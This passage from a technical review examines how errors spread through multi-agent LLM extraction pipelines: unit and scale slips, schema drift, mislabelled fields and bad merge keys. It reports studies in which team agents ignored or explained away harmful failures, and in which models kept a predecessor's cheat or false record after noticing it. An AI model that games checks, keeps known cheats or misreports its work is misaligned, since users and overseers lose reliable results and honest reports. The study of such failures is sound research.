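These leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so they missed it only when they didn't open that log. A harness can reduce such misses by calling the checker once per record, tracking which sources it opened, and rejecting verdicts on the others. These safeguards would matter more for an aggregator that merges hundreds of papers than for a reviewer of sixteen logs.

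### Where errors start and who repairs them

A later agent has a better chance of catching an earlier agent's mistake if it can redo the task. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested eight chains that combined GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in different orders, using 673 multiple-choice questions covering coding, logic and standardised exams. In each chain, a planner proposed an answer, an executor saw the proposal and worked out its own answer, and a critic revised the result. All three agents saw the question, so they were better placed to catch mistakes than an aggregator that can't see the source papers.

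Barrak recorded the answer after each stage, so we can compare the planner's errors with those that remained at the end. The table pools the three sets of questions, using his counts and accuracies.

| Planner | Planner's answer wrong | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (two chains) | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (three chains) | 15.3% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (three chains) | 9.4% | 9.4% |

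Later agents removed about 40% of the errors when GPT-4o was the planner, but produced no net reduction when Gemini was. Much of the improvement came from using stronger models that were better at solving the question. With GPT-4o as the planner, 155 of the 673 answers were wrong when the two later agents were also GPT-4o, compared with 80 when they were Claude and Gemini.

Reviewers also introduce errors. As a critic, Claude corrected a wrong answer in 3.0% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 1.9%. As an executor, Gemini had fewer errors to repair because it never followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, in Barrak's chains. It repaired only 1.3% of cases, and Barrak calls it a weak corrector on that basis. Defined roles and structured hand-offs raised accuracy by up to 36 points on the coding questions, compared with a simpler chain that passed on only the question and a one-letter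 answer. They brought no gain in 7 of 24 comparisons.

### When an agent has the evidence and copies the error anyway

Agents can adopt an upstream agent's wrong answer even when they have access to the source. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions together with the evidence needed to answer them, then added a message from an upstream agent. Of the 2,667 questions that the agents answered correctly without the message, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong with it. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases that the team examined, the agent had copied the wrong answer from the message. Some agents cited the right passage in their reasoning and then gave the wrong answer.

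Having the agent answer before it saw the message didn't solve the problem. Pointing to the exact error helped most, but that requires finding the error first. A general warning helped less. Discarding suspicious messages can remove correct answers, and removing a correct upstream answer lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. On a set of database queries where 61% of upstream answers were wrong, removal helped overall if at least 66% of the detector's alarms were justified. On a set of questions where 13% were wrong, the threshold was 94%. A competent reader agent's error rate is closer to the second case, so a checker that overrides it on weak grounds will probably make the data worse.

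Agents in long runs also fail to use evidence of earlier errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through failed runs of several agent systems. In one of them, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that no agent used. A misread observation took a median of 8.5 steps to show its effect, compared with 5 for an invented fact, but the 8.5-step median is based on only ten cases. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out those in which an agent caught the error in time.

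Later agents sometimes miss a mistake because no agent has correct evidence to check it against. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six kinds of agent team that answered questions with Qwen models. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the input shared by all agents, but only by about 2 to 4 when a single agent received it. In a literature pipeline, the converted text of a paper is such a shared input. If the converter turns 1.2 into 12, a checker that reads the same text as the reader agent will find 12 there and approve it.

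### Why agents in a team check less

Agents may also fail to look for errors because no agent is assigned to check the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

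With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models. In a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability therefore doesn't predict how much worse it performs in a team than alone.

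To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did each of these less often. The programmers stayed within their own modules, and some who noticed a failure left it alone, explained it away or said fixing it was another agent's job. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but only 16% in the recommender task, and the 16% could be chance. Even the 84% is a correlation, because the experiment didn't control which teams tested their work.

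Later agents also sometimes leave inherited mistakes in place. When Wu and colleagues gave leading models a session in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record, the models acted properly in 81% of cases, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding handovers, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final code. The new model had often pointed out that the cheat was wrong but kept it anyway.

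Adding reviewers didn't reliably help the agent teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to edit any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. With these changes, teams roughly matched a single agent for every model on the sepsis task and for every model except Opus 4.6 on the recommender task. The equivalent in an extraction pipeline would be an agent responsible for the merged table that could reopen any paper or overrule any stage. The study didn't test whether such an agent would catch a misplaced decimal point, because its teams had to choose between conflicting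 goals and didn't extract data from papers.

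## Why do units go wrong without an alarm?

A unit error can get past a checking program because the number itself is often copied correctly. Take the three conductivity papers again, and suppose the schema has a single numeric field called "conductivity (mS/cm)". The reader agents copy the printed numbers into it, and no stage converts them:

| Paper | Printed | Stored under "mS/cm" | Correct value | Error |
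|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 mS/cm | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| B | 0.0011 S/cm | 0.0011 | 1.1 | 3 dex too low |
| C | 0.13 S/m | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1 dex too low |

The mean of the stored values is 0.44 mS/cm instead of 1.2, and the one correct record looks like an outlier. The median does not help this time, because it is 0.13, which is too low by a factor of nine.

None of the usual format checks catches a wrong unit. Every entry is a positive decimal number, as the schema requires. Searching the papers for the stored numbers finds all three, since the papers print exactly those digits. A search that tolerates changes of scale, like the one in the perovskite pipeline, would even accept a number that an earlier stage had multiplied by the wrong power of ten. Checking values against a plausible range works only for properties that vary little. Electrolyte conductivities span several powers of ten,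 so 0.13 mS/cm looks like an ordinary value for a less conductive material.

### Units that stand far from their numbers

Many tables give the unit only once, often with a multiplier, and a pipeline can lose either. Manoj and colleagues found four such errors among the piezoelectric coefficients of potassium niobate, which measure how much the crystal deforms in an electric field. The source paper reported them in units of 10⁻¹¹ C/N, but the pipeline stored the same numbers as pm/V. One pm/V equals 10⁻¹² C/N, so a printed 2.0 should have become 20 but stayed 2.0. A dimension check can't catch this, because coulombs per newton and metres per volt have the same dimension.

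All four values with scale errors had passed the pipeline's gate. The team found them by comparing 112 accepted values with a reference made by hand. Checks that needed no reference flagged only two of the four. Another eleven values had the right number but the wrong component label, so scale errors were not the most common kind.

In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) measured how far units appear from their numbers in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. The report gives some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), which differ by a factor of 100. The header with the unit was a median of 13 lines above the figure, and 143 lines above it in the worst case.

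This distance matters because many harnesses cut long documents into chunks and give the model only the chunks that best match its question. When chunks were 800 characters long, 67.4% of those containing figures from a table had no unit, compared with 18.0% at 2,000 characters and 5.4% at 4,000. Tamang and colleagues then wrote a program that finds the last header before each chunk and copies it to the top of the chunk. This reduced the share to 14.7% at 800 characters and 0.3% at 2,000, so ordinary code can largely fix the problem. These percentages don't measure how often the model answers wrongly, and a pipeline that gives the model a whole paper at once doesn't lose units in this way.

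In the same report, interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 per cent became 1100 and 1000 in the converted text, because the converter put the digits in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below. An interest rate of 1,100% looks absurd, but the error is harder to spot without the original in a budget deficit of 26,837.65 crore, which became 2683765.

Only 0.09% of the rows with numbers had a wrong magnitude, and nearly all of the detached decimal points were in two of the report's statements. A reviewer who checked 100 random rows would have less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing a wrong magnitude, but a user who needed one of those two statements could encounter several. These figures come from one document and one converter, so error rates may be higher or lower for other PDFs.

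### Labels that change while the number stays

Besides the conversion step that relabelled numbers without changing them, Manoj and colleagues found five stiffness constants of potassium niobate that were 100 times too small. The source gave the constants in units of 10¹¹ N/m², or 100 GPa, so copying the printed numbers into a field labelled GPa produces this error.

In some records, the text and numeric fields also disagreed. For one stiffness constant, the text field held 783 GPa and the numeric field held 7.83 GPa, which was correct. Comparing the two fields is easy, and it revealed several differences of a factor of 100. But a pipeline can make this comparison only if its schema keeps the original text beside the converted number.

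A program can also mistake one unit for another. In one record, "5 kV/cm" became a temperature of 5 K, and an early audit found that record in the pipeline's most trusted set. The coefficient was unaffected and 5 K is a normal temperature for a cryogenic experiment, so a range check on either field would have passed the record. Anyone who used it would have concluded that the crystal has that coefficient at 5 K.

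Signs get lost in much the same way. A later version of the pipeline turned "0.88% biaxial compressive" into a positive strain, which by convention means the film is stretched.

### Factors hidden in the notation

Two papers can use the same unit and still print different numbers for the same property. Crystal physicists write piezoelectric coefficients either in full tensor notation, with three indices, or in the shorter Voigt notation, with two. The full notation lists a shear deformation twice, as the equal components d₁₃₁ and d₁₁₃. Voigt notation combines them into one coefficient:

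d₁₅ = 2·d₁₃₁.

If a program renames d₁₃₁ to d₁₅ without applying the factor of 2, the value will be wrong by that factor. A unit check can't catch the error because both notations use pm/V. The size of the error is little help either, because real values can differ by as much. Electro-optic coefficients, for instance, can differ by a factor of two or more depending on whether the crystal was free to deform or held rigid. A factor of two between two papers might therefore be a real physical difference or a conversion error, and to find out, someone has to determine which notation each paper used.

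Logarithms cause larger errors. The diffusion coefficient D describes how quickly an element moves through a material. A value of 10⁻¹¹ m²/s equals 10⁻⁷ cm²/s or 10 µm²/s, and some papers print its logarithm, −11. If a pipeline merges only the numbers, the three positive versions of this one measurement span 12 powers of ten, and a check for positive values would catch only the −11.

In an early test, Ghosh, Brodnik and colleagues (*Toward Reliable Ad-hoc Scientific Information Extraction*, 2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to rebuild a handmade table of diffusion coefficients in molten rock. Experts linked unit mismatches to 17.1% of the rows they examined. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the model had no tool for converting units and damaged tables had already ruined most of the extraction.

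A field's meaning can change while its unit and notation stay the same. For example, the number after a ± sign may be a standard deviation in one paper and a standard error in the next.

### Nanometres stored as ångströms

Telling the model which unit to use doesn't guarantee that it will convert. In *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys*, Liu, Booth and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to process 2,267 papers on alloys. The prompt asked for lattice constants in ångströms (Å), each a tenth of a nanometre. A lattice constant is the edge length of the repeating block in a crystal, usually about 3 Å in these materials.

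Of the 1,861 entries with a lattice constant, 310 were below 1 Å, less than the width of a metal atom, and 17 were above 10 Å. The team inspected all seven papers behind the large values and ten of the 166 behind the small ones. Most of the outliers came from papers that used nanometres or picometres, and the model had copied their numbers without converting them. If the sample is representative, roughly one entry in six had a unit error.

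Having the same model check its results against the paper didn't catch the unit errors. The model had stored one value as 0.319 Å instead of 3.19 Å, and on review it marked 0.319 Å as correct. It did the same with another alloy stored at 0.323 Å. The model could convert units in at least one case, where it correctly turned 0.255 nm into 2.55 Å. But that number was a Burgers vector, which describes a defect in the crystal, and the model recorded it as the lattice constant. This error was harder to see in a histogram than the unconverted values because 2.55 Å is close to the normal range.

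Liu and colleagues report 87% precision and 93% recall for lattice constants, but they excluded the anomalous values before drawing the test sample. The scores therefore apply to data after someone has found and removed the worst unit errors. Three newer models from 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar or better scores on the same sample. Because the sample excluded the outliers, we can't tell whether these models would have converted the nanometres.

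### How well do models convert when the unit is in front of them?

Controlled tests can separate unit conversion from the rest of the extraction. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested five systems on pairs of simple word problems. One version used the unit that the answer required, and the other stated the same quantity in a smaller unit. The systems were compressed versions of small or mid-sized, openly available models: Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, two versions of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. All except GPT-OSS ran with their reasoning mode off.

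Four of the five models answered between 97.1% and 99.9% of the converted problems correctly, but Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%. Of its 301 errors, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten. One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but gave the answer as 3,630 metres.

Nearly all of the power-of-ten errors came from two of the four problem types. The model got 98.0% of problems right when it had to add volumes, but only 44.3% when it had to multiply a length. A quick trial with a few volume problems would have suggested that the model converts units reliably.

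The same experiment also shows that a format check is a poor test of units. The scoring program accepted "3630 meters" but rejected hundreds of correct answers in scientific notation, because it allowed 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴. Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5% on those problems under the strict format and 99.6% after Atta-Duncan normalised the notation.

In a pipeline, an agent may also receive work in a unit it didn't expect. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. In some versions, the partial solution switched units halfway. It might state, for example, that eight runs of 30 minutes make 14,400 seconds. The arithmetic was correct, so the experiment measured how models handle a change of unit and not how they handle a mistake. Four of the results, for 100 problems each,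 were:

| Model | Accuracy, original units | Accuracy, switched units |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (very small) | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024, small) | 97% | 77% |
| GPT 5.2 (2025) | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 100% | 98% |

The 13 models lost about 9 points on average, but only the losses of the first two models in the table were statistically significant. Many of the questions didn't name a unit for the answer. If a question asks how long a task takes, 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes, but the scoring accepted only one number. Some of the answers counted as errors were therefore correct in another unit. These answers would do no harm in a conversation, where a person reads the word "seconds", but a merging program that keeps only the number would store 9,600 in a column of minutes.

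Checkers can miss a wrong scale or reject a correct unit conversion. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested both problems by pairing sentences from scientific sources with restatements. Some restatements changed a quantity by a factor of ten or more. Six ready-made fact-checking models identified none of these as scale errors, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two large models from 2026, reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.96 on them.

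Zhang also tested for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct values, by converting the units in correct restatements, for instance 95 °C to 368.15 K. A version of ModernBERT, a small language model that he had trained for this task, accepted only 36.5% and labelled most of the rest as scale errors. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 83.4%. After further training on examples generated with a units library, the small model accepted 98.2%. A gate with the weakness the small model had before the further training would damage a database, because it would hold back values that an earlier stage had converted correctly and let unconverted ones through.

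These experiments, none of which used the strongest models of late 2026, suggest that good models seldom fail at a simple conversion when they are given the number, its unit and the required unit. That leaves cases where the unit is missing from the text the model receives, and cases where two stages of a pipeline can both do the conversion.

### Two conversions, or none

The second problem occurred in a pipeline for dark-matter research. Physicists who search for very light dark-matter particles usually find none, and publish an upper limit on how strongly such particles could interact with ordinary matter. The limit is a curve in a figure, and volunteers trace these curves and collect them in a public repository. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, Yuan and Ramanathan (2026) describe a system they built to do this with language models.

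The coupling, g, is the strength of the interaction. Some papers plot g and others plot g², 1/g-like quantities, decay rates or lifetimes. One paper plotted g² for electrons, but the repository needed g, so one stage had to take the square root. The model that read the figure and the code that ran after it could each do this, and sometimes both or neither did.

Suppose the true coupling is 10⁻⁸, so the figure shows 10⁻¹⁶. The three possible outcomes are:

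- one square root gives 10⁻⁸, which is correct;
- no square root leaves 10⁻¹⁶, which is 8 dex too low;
- two square roots give 10⁻⁴, which is 4 dex too high.

Yuan and Ramanathan put the errors from both mistakes at about 8 dex in a version of the pipeline that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. That can only be a rough figure for both, because for any one coupling, skipping the square root causes twice the error in dex of taking it twice. In both cases the model read the curve correctly, and the entire error came from the hand-off.

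A missing square root is harder to correct than a wrong prefix. Reading milli as micro shifts every value by 3 dex, so multiplying by a single factor corrects them all. The shift from a missing square root depends on the value, at 8 dex for a coupling of 10⁻⁸ and 10 dex for one of 10⁻¹⁰, so it changes the curve's shape as well as its position.

### Convert once, in reviewed code

The fix was to let only one stage convert values. The model now returns the values exactly as the figure shows them and names the quantity on the axis. Code then looks up that quantity in a registry of human-reviewed conversion rules and applies the matching rule once. With this change, the values extracted from the paper that plotted g² came within 0.04 dex of the curve in the repository.

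For paper B, the reader agent would return "0.0011", "S/cm" and "ionic conductivity". The registry would supply the conversion factor of 1,000, and the database would store 1.1 mS/cm next to the original entry. If the unit were missing, the code would have no rule to apply and could hold the record instead of assuming a unit.

Many entries in the dark-matter registry are more than simple factors:

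| Quantity in the paper | Conversion to the stored quantity | Effect of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mixing strength of a dark photon, ε² | Square root | Depends on the value |
| Axion decay constant, f | Reciprocal, 1/f | High and low values change places |
| Coupling to a proton or neutron, in GeV⁻¹ | Multiply by twice the particle's mass in GeV | Factor of 1.9, or 0.27 dex |
| Oscillating electric dipole moment | Multiply by m/√(2ρ) | Different at every point of the curve |

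In the last row, m is the mass of the dark-matter particle and ρ is the local density of dark matter. The conversion therefore needs another field from the same record, and an error in that field makes the result wrong.

The registry works only if the code identifies the quantity correctly. An earlier version searched the model's description for familiar symbols. It found g_p inside the product g_s·g_p, a different quantity, and applied g_p's conversion rule to the product. The code now has to match the whole description. If the description contradicts the axis label, the code uses the label. It sends any quantity without a rule to a person, which happened with 20 of the 329 papers in one run. Letting a model derive missing rules during extraction recovered only a few cases.

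Automatic repairs can spoil a correct value. When a curve is implausible, the pipeline can multiply it by a factor from a list of common unit factors to bring it into the expected range. A correct curve of g² lies far below the range expected for g, so it looks like a curve of g with a missing power of ten. Multiplying it by a suitable factor would move it into that range but leave it with the wrong shape, and a range check would then pass it. Yuan and Ramanathan therefore switch this repair off whenever the quantity on the axis is in doubt.

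The code uses the size of the numbers in one situation. If the model labels its values as g² but they lie in the range expected for g, the code treats the square root as already taken and doesn't take it again. In one paper this prevented an error of 6 dex. The rule is still a guess based on typical coupling values, and it could be wrong for a truly unusual result.

Designs other than a registry can also work. An agent that the same team built later does its own conversions, and it agreed with the repository more often overall than the pipeline did. In one paper, the agent used the printed equation to convert a decay rate into a coupling, while the pipeline had quoted the equation but left the values unconverted. But the agent differs from the pipeline in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the registry.

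A wrong factor in a central registry is a systematic error, so comparing papers won't expose it. The benchmark couldn't expose it either, because it converted the extracted and reference curves with the same registry, so the factor cancels out of the comparison. The conversion factors therefore need separate tests. An AI physics assistant derived the factors, and the team checked them against the repository's code and the physics literature. For the dipole-moment rule, the team also found papers that had published the same limit in both forms. The converted curves agreed with the published ones to within 0.13 to 0.26 dex, or a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

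## What happens when agents do not agree on fields, labels and names?

Schema drift can spoil a merged table even when every unit is right, for instance when one agent renames a field or uses it for a different quantity. Agreement between agents has four levels:

1. The output parses, which means that a program can read it as JSON.
2. It contains all the required fields.
3. Each field holds the right kind of value, such as a number where the schema asks for one.
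4. Each field means the same thing to the agent that fills it and to the stage that uses it.

Code can test the first three levels without the source paper, but not the fourth. Suppose two reader agents process papers A and B on the gel electrolyte and return these records:

```json
{"material": "Gel electrolyte G", "conductivity_mS_cm": 1.2, "temperature_C": 25}
{"material": "Gel electrolyte G", "conductivity_mS_cm": 1.1, "temperature_C": 60}
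```

Both records parse and have all three fields, with numbers where they should be. Both laboratories measured at 25 °C, but the second reader recorded the gel's curing temperature instead. Checking that the numbers appear in the papers would not catch this error. If the aggregator merged records by material and temperature, it would treat the two values as measurements under different conditions. A user might then conclude that heating slightly lowers the gel's conductivity, although heating normally raises it. Naming the field "measurement_temperature_C" would probably have prevented the mistake.

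### Output that a program can't read

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models return parseable JSON that fits the schema. It used 35 PDFs and five schemas with 12 to 369 fields. People spent 68 hours preparing the correct answers. Six models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) each received a whole PDF with its schema and had to return everything in one answer. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

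| Documents | Fields in schema | Length of correct answer | Valid outputs | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3,400 tokens | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 900 tokens | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,400 tokens | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,200 tokens | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 24,400 tokens | 0% | 0% |

Only 107 of the 210 outputs were valid, and none of the 42 for the financial reports were. Of those 42, 19 were empty and 20 failed because of a stray comma before a closing bracket, which a more tolerant parser would accept. The 0% result for the financial reports therefore partly reflects a strict parser, although nobody knows how accurate those 20 outputs would have been once repaired.

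Research papers and financial reports require outputs of about the same length, but 14 of 36 outputs were valid for the papers and none were valid for the reports. The number of distinct fields therefore seems to matter as well as the length, though two kinds of document are too few to be sure. The study didn't test the obvious remedy of splitting a large schema into several requests. It tested models from 2025, so its failure rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

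The scoring method distinguishes a field with a value, a field explicitly set to null and a field that is absent. It counts an absent field as an omission if the paper contains a value, and a supplied value as a hallucination if the correct entry is null. An aggregator can use the same distinction. A null temperature means the reader agent found none in the paper, while an absent temperature field may mean the agent never checked.

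Providers also offer a structured-output mode, which restricts the model at each step to tokens that fit the schema. When Ferguson and colleagues used it, the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. Of the 30 lost outputs, 26 were for the résumé schema, which every provider's interface rejected. Where the interface accepted the schema, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields in research papers rose from 6% to 51%, but GPT-5's share in credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%.

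*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared five ways of requesting JSON from 22 openly available models, using 995 synthetic office emails. The methods that ensured a valid structure also increased the number of errors in the content. A team that judges its pipeline by the share of valid outputs could therefore choose a prompt that produces more content errors.

### Valid output with missing contents

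Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a failure at the second level. An engineering team built a prototype that used a single prompt to turn operators' shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew. In tests on synthetic logs, every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. A crew member who found an empty section couldn't tell whether nothing had happened or the model had dropped the events.

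The team checked every output field and found that the log already contained the values for more than half of them. Code now copies those values, and the model only assigns log entries to sections and fills the fields that need interpretation. Each of the model's answers includes the log entry's ID, which code uses to join the answer to the original entry. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

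With this design, 47% of the summaries for 15 test logs met the requirements. In every failing case, the operator had logged no system conditions, so there was nothing to put in some sections. The team changed the code to write an entry listing what it had examined and stating that it had found nothing. This and related fixes raised compliance to 73% and then to 100%, where it stayed after the team changed models.

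The 100% shows only that the sections exist and have content, which the code now ensures. The model may still have put entries in the wrong sections. The original 0% is also hard to interpret because the test counted an empty section as a failure even if nothing had happened during the shift.

Measurements in papers don't come with stable IDs the way log entries do, but a literature pipeline could create an ID for each table cell or sentence before the model reads the text. It could then merge two agents' outputs from the same paper with a simple lookup, though matching measurements across papers would still be difficult.

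### Repairing renamed fields by their spelling

A model may also return the right value under a field name that isn't in the schema. Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, had to deal with this when they built a dataset of 4,383 cold-spray experiments. Cold spraying shoots metal powder at a surface so fast that it bonds without melting. OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) sometimes changed field names from the 144-field schema, for instance returning "Laser_PWR_Value" instead of "Laser_Power_Value".

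Code compared each unexpected field name with those missing from the same record and scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. The laser example scored 0.94. If the best match reached 0.8, the code moved the value to the missing field. This repaired 78 experiments from 36 papers. Another 40 papers still had records that didn't fit the schema, so people extracted their data by hand.

Price and colleagues inspected the repairs and found no wrong match above 0.8. But similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning. Suppose a schema expects "Ionic_Conductivity_Value" and a reader agent returns "Electronic_Conductivity_Value". In an electrolyte, the second quantity describes an unwanted leakage of electrons and should be close to zero. One common measure of similarity doubles the number of characters that two names share in the same order and divides by their combined length. Here it gives

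2 × 23 / (24 + 29) = 0.87,

so the program would store the leakage as the ionic conductivity.

The program can also miss a true match. "Youngs_Modulus_Value" and "Elastic_Modulus_Value" name the same property, but they score only 0.73, so the program would not match them. Comparing names only with missing fields makes false matches less likely, because a value can't move into a field that is already full. A human-approved list of synonyms is safer still, provided that the program sends unknown names for review instead of matching them to the nearest spelling.

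### The right number in the wrong slot

At the fourth level, the field names are correct but the values under them belong elsewhere. In a diagnostic run of the electro-optic pipeline, Manoj and colleagues found that nearly half of the false positives were correct numbers in the wrong slot. Precision was 0.74 when judged by the number alone.

An agent can extract the correct value of a Pockels coefficient but mislabel it. It may assign the value to the wrong component, and so to the wrong crystal directions. It may record the wrong boundary condition, listing a value for a rigidly held crystal as one for a crystal free to deform. Or it may record the electrons' contribution to the effect as the total.

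Some labeling errors have simple causes. A rule-based extractor attached numbers to the nearest label, so it stored the tensor subscript 1133 as the uncertainty of the preceding value. It also stored "modes 4–6", where the numbers identify vibrations of the crystal, as a Pockels coefficient because the word "Pockels" appeared in the same sentence.

Stricter rules for labels catch more of these errors but also reject correct data. In the latest run, the gate held or rejected 402 of 816 values, nearly half of them because of a damaged, incomplete or unrecognised label. Some of those labels were valid but unusual, such as γ, which a few papers use for the coefficient that others call r. After the team added this synonym, the pipeline recovered one crystal's complete set of five coefficients, which it would otherwise have discarded.

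Biology has the same problem with quantities that look alike. Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues built AutoTPD, a database of compounds that make a cell destroy a chosen protein, and describe it in *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026). Its Dmax field records the largest share of the protein that a compound can remove. Some papers report only the share removed at a single dose, and the pipeline sometimes stored that figure as Dmax. Both are percentages between 0 and 100, so checking type or range cannot separate them. Storing a single-dose figure as Dmax was the most common error among the incorrect new records that the team reviewed for PROTACs, one of the two classes of compound in the database.

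Source papers sometimes use one label for values obtained in different ways. In the cold-spray literature, "yield strength" can be measured by stretching a specimen or estimated by pressing a tip into its surface, and the two methods can give different results. Price and colleagues had a model flag values from non-standard methods, and it flagged 156 elastic moduli and 38 of the 506 yield strengths. They kept these values and recorded the method so that users can exclude them.

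### When do two records describe the same thing?

Even correctly labelled records can merge badly. The same measurement appears twice if the merge key is too strict, and different measurements become one if it is too loose.

Rao and colleagues tested several keys for matching records when they compared AutoTPD with other datasets. The strictest has five fields: the compound, the protein it targets, the recruiter (the enzyme that marks the protein for destruction), the assay type and the cell line. A looser key has only the first three. Two manually compiled databases matched none of the experts' reference records on the five-field key, because most of their entries lacked an assay type or cell line. On the three-field key, their F1 scores were 0.43 and 0.69.

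The three-field key, however, omits the cell line, so a program using it would combine the results for a compound that works well in one cell line and poorly in another. If a team handles an often-blank field by letting a blank match any value, a record without a cell line would match records for both cell line X and cell line Y, and could link two measurements that should stay separate.

Longer keys are also more sensitive to differences in naming. Rao and colleagues compared their own output with the reference records in two ways. In one, names with the same meaning counted as equal, and in the other they had to be identical. The F1 scores for molecular glues, the other class of compound, and PROTACs were:

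| Key | Glues, same meaning | Glues, identical names | PROTACs, same meaning | PROTACs, identical names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fields | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Five fields | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The sharp fall in the second row happens because papers name assays and cell lines differently. One record may have "CK1α-HiBiT assay" where another has "HiBiT".

One wrong entry in a key can affect many records. In one of the handmade databases, 11 records from a single paper listed the recruiter as "Unknown", while the experts had identified it as SIAH1. The records failed to match, so each counted as both a false record and a missing one. In a merged database, each of the 11 measurements would have appeared twice.

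A model can match synonyms, but not reliably. Rao and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether pairs of differing names meant the same thing. Its answers agreed with the experts' on 77% of pairs for glues and 82% for PROTACs. When they repeated a subset of the questions, the answers for about a quarter of the pairs varied across three attempts. Most of the consistent errors were failures to match true synonyms, which would leave duplicates. In a few cases, the model matched different constructs, such as eGFP-SD36 and eGFP-SD40. Rao and colleagues had experts review these decisions and stored the corrected answers for reuse, which also keeps answers the same between runs.

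Cleaning up names by hand takes knowledge of the field. Price and colleagues found 19 descriptions of one stainless steel powder and reduced 635 names for spraying equipment to 57. Ti64, Grade 5 titanium and TC4 are names for the same alloy. Grade 23 is a purer version that belongs in its own category, even though it looks like another name for the same alloy.

### Measurements that count twice

Duplicates can also arise within one paper. AutoTPD reads the main text and the supplementary files in separate rounds and may extract the same assay from both. Its code removes duplicates by comparing seven fields, including the measured values. This keeps repeat measurements with different results, but it can miss duplicates whose values were rounded differently. The team found one value recorded as both 25.12 and 25.1 nM after a conversion from a logarithm. If one round had returned 25.12 and another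 25.1, the code would have kept both records.

Standardising labels can create duplicates too. In a tetragonal crystal, two of the horizontal directions are equivalent, so the coefficients r₂₃ and r₁₃ must be equal. Manoj and colleagues therefore mapped both labels to r₁₃. But some papers list both components, and after the mapping 12 records counted the same measurement twice. A program can prevent this by checking for duplicates again after standardising the labels.

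A splitting error can also look like extra data. One cold-spray paper described six experiments and gave the strength and hardness for each. The model returned twelve experiments, six with only strength and six with only hardness. Every number was correct, but a user could no longer study how strength and hardness relate.

Values that a paper quotes from other work are harder to find, because they may be recorded with the wrong material or conditions and so have a different merge key from the original. The electro-optic gate stopped 86 values that papers had quoted for comparison. For one cold-spray record, the model extracted two strength values from a paper that was only summarising another team's experiments. A label for quoted values, like LitCurate's, can catch such cases, but the reader agent has to assign it while it still has the surrounding text.

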